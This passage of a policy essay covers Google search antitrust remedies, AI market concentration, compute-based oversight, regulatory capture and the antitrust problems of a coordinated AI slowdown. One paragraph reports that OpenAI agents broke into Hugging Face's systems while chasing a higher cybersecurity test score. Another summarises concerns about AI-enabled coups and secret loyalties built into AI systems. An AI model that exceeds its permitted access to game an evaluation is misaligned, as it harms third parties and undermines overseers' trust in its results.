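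Mehta refused to ban the payments mainly because losing the money could hurt phone makers, carriers and browser companies, and in turn their customers. Cooper and colleagues propose a compromise they call "Pay for Half". Google could pay a phone maker for default placement on at most half the devices in each product line. The phone maker could sell the position on the other half to a competitor, or leave Google there without payment.

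Two further rules would stop Google from getting around the limit. Google could pay no more than 40 percent of the search revenue from a device, slightly above the 36 percent that Apple now receives. Without this cap, it could pay double for the permitted half and expect the rest in return. The phones would also have to be chosen at random, so that Google couldn't keep only the customers worth most to advertisers.

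A competitor would bid for the other half only if it expected enough people to stay, and Mehta thought many would switch back to Google. But the random selection would produce the evidence Santesteban wants. If two groups of similar people started with different defaults, the difference in what they used a year later would show how much defaults matter. Scott Morton has an interest in the dispute because she is an expert witness for British advertisers seeking damages from Google.

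### Trusting new competitors

Other scholars think courts do the most good by stopping the illegal conduct and leaving new companies to restore competition. Truth on the Market's *Avoiding Misguided Remedies in the Google Search Antitrust Case* (2025) accepts that a payment ban has some connection to Google's violation, but warns that it could cripple competition among browsers. It argues that most of the government's other proposals have no such connection. Melamed's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) agrees with the decision not to break Google up, but finds inconsistencies in how the judge ended the illegal agreements.

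Moss (2025), in *Court Highlights DOJ Overreach and Refocuses on Consumer Welfare*, argues that courts are badly suited to supervising a complex industry for years. The rise of AI supports this argument. Google's competitors changed almost completely between the 2023 trial and the 2025 hearing, so a remedy designed around Bing would have missed ChatGPT.

This school also fears that data sharing weakens the incentive to invest, a concern Google's economist raised in court. Similar worries were a key reason the D.C. Circuit refused in 2004 to order broader disclosure of Microsoft's technology.

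The case for relying on new entrants to check dominant firms is much stronger in AI than in search. Investors have put enormous sums into AI labs, and Google has had to compete with those labs. The evidence is mixed on whether this competition constrains Google's search engine. Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years. But AI Overviews had raised Google's American queries by 1.5 to 2 percent, and the American Economic Liberties Project sees no sign that Google's share of search has shrunk since the judgment took effect.

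Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that the remedies can succeed even if Google remains the market leader. That seems right, because a competitor with a tenth of the market can still force Google to improve. Market share alone is therefore a poor measure of whether the judgment has worked.

### Rules set in advance

A third group prefers to set rules before a company has broken the law, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does. This approach is faster. The Commission reached its Android decision in less than six months, while more than five years passed between the US government's lawsuit and the date the American judgment took effect.

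Vipra and Korinek proposed two kinds of regulation for AI in 2023. The first would keep the market open to new companies by watching for prices set below cost to drive out competitors and for mergers or exclusive arrangements along the supply chain. They were particularly concerned that a company with the best model would use it to dominate the products that others build on it. Dominance would then spread from AI to other markets, rather than from search to AI. The second kind would treat the makers of the most advanced models somewhat like electricity companies, with reasonable prices, quality standards and equal access for customers.

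Utility-style rules make sense if one or two companies are going to dominate. So far that hasn't happened at the frontier, where the leading group changed between July and November 2026. Regulating prices now could lock in the companies that are ahead. The proposals for keeping the market open don't assume a monopoly will form, and they would already be useful. Vipra and Korinek saw less need to intervene in the market for models behind the frontier, where they expected intense competition.

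Advance rules can also go out of date. The Android decision covers 11 features that matter to assistants in 2026, and Google could add a twelfth. Google would still have a general duty under the Digital Markets Act to open that feature to competitors, but the Commission might have to start another proceeding to specify how.

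## What concentration means for governing advanced AI

A few labs lead AI, and a few companies own most of the chips. This concentration has an advantage for people who worry about dangerous AI, because a government can inspect a handful of companies more easily than thousands. The drawback is that those companies can influence the rules and may become more powerful than the governments supervising them.

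### Chips as a means of oversight

The best-known argument for supervising AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Its authors included researchers at OpenAI and several universities. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. A developer can't build a frontier model without a very large amount of compute.
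2. Outsiders can detect compute on that scale, because it takes thousands of special chips in a datacenter that draws a lot of power. They can also measure it.
3. A government can keep chips from someone, because they are physical objects. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model.
4. Only a few companies design the chips, make them, or build the machines that make them, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few suppliers.
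5. Governments can therefore use compute to see who is building powerful models, steer resources towards useful ones and enforce rules.

The paper describes several possible measures. Cloud companies could report large training runs, and governments could keep an international registry of chips. Chips could limit how many others they connect to, or block a very large run until several parties approve it. The authors disagreed about which of these would be desirable, and some of the technology still needed basic research.

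The United States adopted the reporting idea before the paper appeared. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk" and requires the model's developer to assess that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the company had helped to pass it and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

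Governments have used compute most forcefully through export controls, such as the American restrictions on chip sales to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited sales to most other countries too, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Governments can clearly withhold chips, but it is hard to base a safety system on controls that change this much with each shift in policy.

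Since then, American officials have dealt more directly with the labs. In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Testing by agreement is practical only because there are so few labs, and it depends on their continued cooperation.

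### How a few companies could gain too much power

The opposite argument starts from the same small number of companies:

1. The leading companies know more about frontier AI than any regulator does, and they can spend far more on lobbying than their smaller competitors.
2. Governments come to depend on them for technology and expert advice.
3. The companies can therefore get rules that suit them, or avoid rules altogether.
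4. As AI takes over work that people used to do, whoever controls it needs the cooperation of fewer people.
5. A few executives, or officials allied with them, could end up with power that nobody can check.

Rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends them to, because much of the cost of complying is the same for everyone. A $10 million compliance bill would be 0.06 percent of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026, but half of a startup's $20 million annual revenue. Vipra and Korinek note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has held up the EU's data protection law as a model for regulating AI. Some analysts suspected he liked it because big companies found it easier to comply.

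Several events of 2026 look like regulatory capture, or at least the start of it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal AI rules on 2 June, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. In August the White House reviewed a plan for vetting new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but did not intend to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Startups can't comply with rules they aren't allowed to read, and smaller labs were unhappy with the decision, according to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

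On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord was voluntary, according to Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* makes a similar complaint about earlier years, arguing that government interest in AI's extreme risks mostly strengthened officials' ties to the industry, since nearly all the resulting safety efforts were voluntary and led by companies.

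Critics make the same charge against Amodei, who proposed in June that the government test frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's lead, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* later made that accusation. His motives don't settle whether the rule is good. Anyone can read his proposal and argue with it, which makes it a weaker example of capture than the unpublished White House plan.

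The claims about unchecked power are more speculative. A coup has always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part, and AI systems could replace some of them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a leader could have AI systems made loyal to him personally, that someone could build a secret loyalty into them, or that a small group could have capabilities nobody else has.

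Exclusive access to dangerous capabilities already exists in a mild form. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. For some time, a few employees and officials knew of security flaws that the public did not. The companies appear to have behaved responsibly, but the public's protection depended on their decision to do so.

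A government that controlled the world's chips would have great power too. Sastry and colleagues list centralised power, threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among the risks of their own proposals. They recommend exempting small amounts of compute and using these controls only where it would be too late to act after the harm. Oversight through a few companies is therefore safest when the overseer is independent of them and its rules are public, two conditions that the American arrangements of 2026 met poorly.

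### Racing with many competitors or few

Vipra and Korinek see safety risks in competition as well as in concentration. Labs that compete hard may cut back on safety research and release models before anyone has found the problems. On this view, a single responsible developer would be safer because society would have time to adapt. But a dominant company can also use its monopoly profits to buy chips, hire researchers and build more powerful models faster.

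A made-up example shows why competing labs might rush even if none of them wants to. Two labs can each spend three extra months on safety tests. If both do, each earns $10 billion. If only one does, it earns $4 billion and the other earns $14 billion. If neither does, each earns $8 billion. Whatever its competitor chooses, a lab makes $4 billion more by skipping the tests. Both therefore skip them, and each earns $2 billion less than if both had tested. A promise to test would help only if each lab could check that the other was keeping it.

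In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the leading labs as facing a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's agents had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman paused OpenAI's training and said the industry might have to pace itself. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government that week to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

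Google's record supports both concerns raised by Vipra and Korinek. Before ChatGPT, search profits paid for Google's language model research, and weak competition slowed the release of its models much more than it slowed the research.

Breaking up a platform would speed up the AI race only if it created another serious lab or put an existing one under more pressure. Selling Chrome would have done neither. Separating Google DeepMind from Google would have left the number of leading labs the same, but DeepMind would have needed outside investors, whose demand for products might have sped it up. It would also have had less money, which might have slowed it down. It is hard to guess which effect would have been stronger, and no American court has come close to ordering such a split.

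The data-sharing orders are unlikely to speed the AI race because they do little to improve frontier capability. The European order forbids training general-purpose models on the data, and click data seems to add little to pre-training. Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that remedies designed for platforms, including compulsory data sharing, would not transfer wholesale to foundation models. The orders could still help a lab indirectly if better search results brought it more customers and the revenue paid for more chips. By contrast, a government that subsidised a huge computing cluster for new labs would add competitors to the race.

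### What competitors may agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Sharing safety research would normally get this more lenient treatment, but an agreement to improve products more slowly looks much more like a cartel limiting what it sells.

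Under the Sherman Act, a good cause doesn't excuse a restraint on competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because the Act doesn't allow companies to argue that competition itself is harmful.

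Labs have so far cooperated mostly on uncontroversial matters. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). Their joint statement on cryptography, described as rare in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026), resembles an ordinary warning about a security flaw. The companies had made their discoveries separately and consulted the government about what to disclose. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted both to pause their cryptography research, but they announced no pause.

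One part of the statement comes closer to raising an antitrust problem. Both companies are adding safeguards so that their models won't help people develop attacks on widely used cryptography. If each company decided this alone, a court would have no agreement to examine, but if they decided it together, a customer could complain that two competitors had agreed to make their products less useful. A court would probably accept such a narrow limit, but the companies would have to defend it.

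In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limit the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption from antitrust law, and that the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

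On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages. Their complaint relies on public statements, not leaked documents, and describes a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The lawsuit may fail, because executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to anything, but Lehane's remark about several weeks of work gives the plaintiffs something to investigate.

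A company can lawfully slow down on its own. In late November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, so investors evidently didn't expect this to cost much. A longer delay would be harder to bear alone. The legal site Lawfare quotes a leading lab's commitment to slow down or pause if competitors did so "in a verifiable manner". Stating that intent is lawful, but the talks needed to carry it out might not be.

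People have proposed several ways out:

- **A broad exemption.** AI companies asked Congress and regulators for one that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's answer in its headline. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.
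- **Official guidance.** Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, looks for ways to permit cooperation without giving up the core of competition law. Lawfare also carried a proposal that the Justice Department and the FTC promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.
- **Existing routes.** Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks labs already have more room than the debate suggests. One old law, for example, limits damages to the actual loss when joint research ventures notify the government in advance. It would probably not protect a promise to hold back a product.
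- **Supervised talks.** Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and suggest a structure for safety talks instead.

Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. One noted that industries have often passed off anticompetitive standards as safety measures. The experts' opposition is notable because the Chamber is a business lobby and big businesses want the exemption.

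Guidance is probably the best of these for joint testing and research, since the agencies can change it easily. It would not make a slowdown legally safe, because consumers could still sue despite a letter from the Justice Department. Legislation could make a slowdown safe if Congress set the pace, since each lab would be obeying a law rather than agreeing with its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) now proposes legislation with five parts, including outside testing, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and rules on the overall pace.

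A safety agreement is easier to reach and to check when there are few leading labs. The same is true of a price-fixing agreement, so antitrust authorities are unlikely to relax their scrutiny just because the labs are worried about safety.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Any slowdown depends on someone being able to check that it is happening, and Amodei's first step was to let outsiders work inside the labs. Anthropic announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

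Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't fine a lab or stop a training run. Karpf is right about the difference in power, though a public report could still alarm customers, investors and Congress. The arrangement would be much stronger if a law required it, as Amodei proposes.

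Oversight of frontier AI labs is also concentrated. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets it compare them, but a mistake in its methods would affect its assessments of both. It would also have to avoid passing commercial secrets between the labs, or they could face another antitrust complaint.

### A rule for the largest owners of chips

Suppose a law required every company that owned AI chips equivalent to at least a million Nvidia H100s to have outside tests done before it used or released a new model. By Epoch AI's estimates, the law would cover Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI. It would cover Amazon, whose best open-weight model is about six months behind the frontier, but not OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their chips. Those two accounted for 48 percent of the compute that the five leading labs used in December 2025.

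The law could close this gap by making the big owners check their customers, so that nobody could rent a large cluster for an untested model. The results would then look like this:

| Who | Owners only | Owners and their customers |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Missed | Covered where they rent from the big owners |
| A lab that rents from a smaller cloud company | Missed | Missed |
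| Moonshot, DeepSeek | Missed | Missed, unless they rent from a big American owner |
| Someone running a downloaded model | Missed | Mostly missed |

The threshold leaves out smaller cloud companies that could still host large training runs. Under the rough assumptions used earlier for Grok 4, a cluster of 200,000 chips, a fifth of the threshold, could finish a training run of that size in 72 days.

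A threshold based on the computation used in training would cover such a lab wherever it rented computing power, but it would miss labs that train their models efficiently. On those same assumptions, training DeepSeek's V3 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of Europe's threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's. Yet the model DeepSeek built on V3 came within a few months of the frontier.

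The law would control who gets a new capability first, but not who has it two years later, because open-weight models catch up. The best of them was 93 days behind the frontier in early December. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 at the frontier today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. These are the costs of running a model, not training one, so the biggest companies will still reach each new capability first.

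Three months' warning could still be useful, depending on how quickly people can prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems by the end of June 2027 at the latest, with critical systems sooner. That is up to seven months for two of the most capable technology companies in the world, and hospitals and small banks will take longer. The labs' unreleased models are ahead of their public ones, so the real warning is probably longer than 93 days.

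If the law slows the companies it covers, it also shortens the warning the public gets before open-weight developers catch up. Parekh reports that Amodei wants labs to be legally required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If covered companies had to delay public releases by 90 days, an open-weight developer that kept its pace would be only three days behind. But open-weight developers might slow down too, because they learn from what the leading companies publish and sometimes from the answers their models give.

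Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He expects that making very advanced AI safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries need an agreement. He may be too pessimistic about the safety research, but he is right that a domestic slowdown won't be enough if the research takes longer than the lead lasts. An owner-based law makes sense as a way to test the most powerful models first and give defenders a few months, but it can't keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

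### Personal data and public datasets

Concentrated data raises different issues from concentrated compute, which matters because of what firms can build with it. Chat logs reveal personal information, since people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and lawsuits, often at length. At its 2025 pace, ChatGPT alone receives about 900 billion prompts a year.

The companies' rules for these conversations can change. In 2025 Anthropic began training on consumers' chats unless they opted out, and keeping those chats for up to five years. That December, Meta began using conversations with its assistant to choose ads. Courts can also override a company's promises. In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a judge made the company keep chats that users had deleted, and later ordered it to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. A single company that holds so many private conversations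 is a tempting target for hackers, litigants and governments.

The usual remedy for concentrated search data is to make firms share it, but this would work poorly for chat logs. Google's rule of sharing only searches made by at least 30 users would remove almost every long conversation if applied to chats, and the European Commission's looser method also drops long queries. A regulator that ordered labs to share chats would probably get data that were either useless or unsafe for users' privacy. Letting people take their own history to another chatbot avoids this problem because each user decides who sees it, and it would also make switching easier.

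Public datasets help with both competition and oversight. In 2025, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and its partners published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Small models trained on it did about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size. Models like these are far from the frontier, but a university could start with this dataset without asking a platform for data.

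Outsiders can also inspect a public dataset. In December 2023 Stanford researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION's public collection of captioned pictures. LAION withdrew the collection and released a cleaned version the next year. Outside researchers can't search Google's or OpenAI's training data in the same way.
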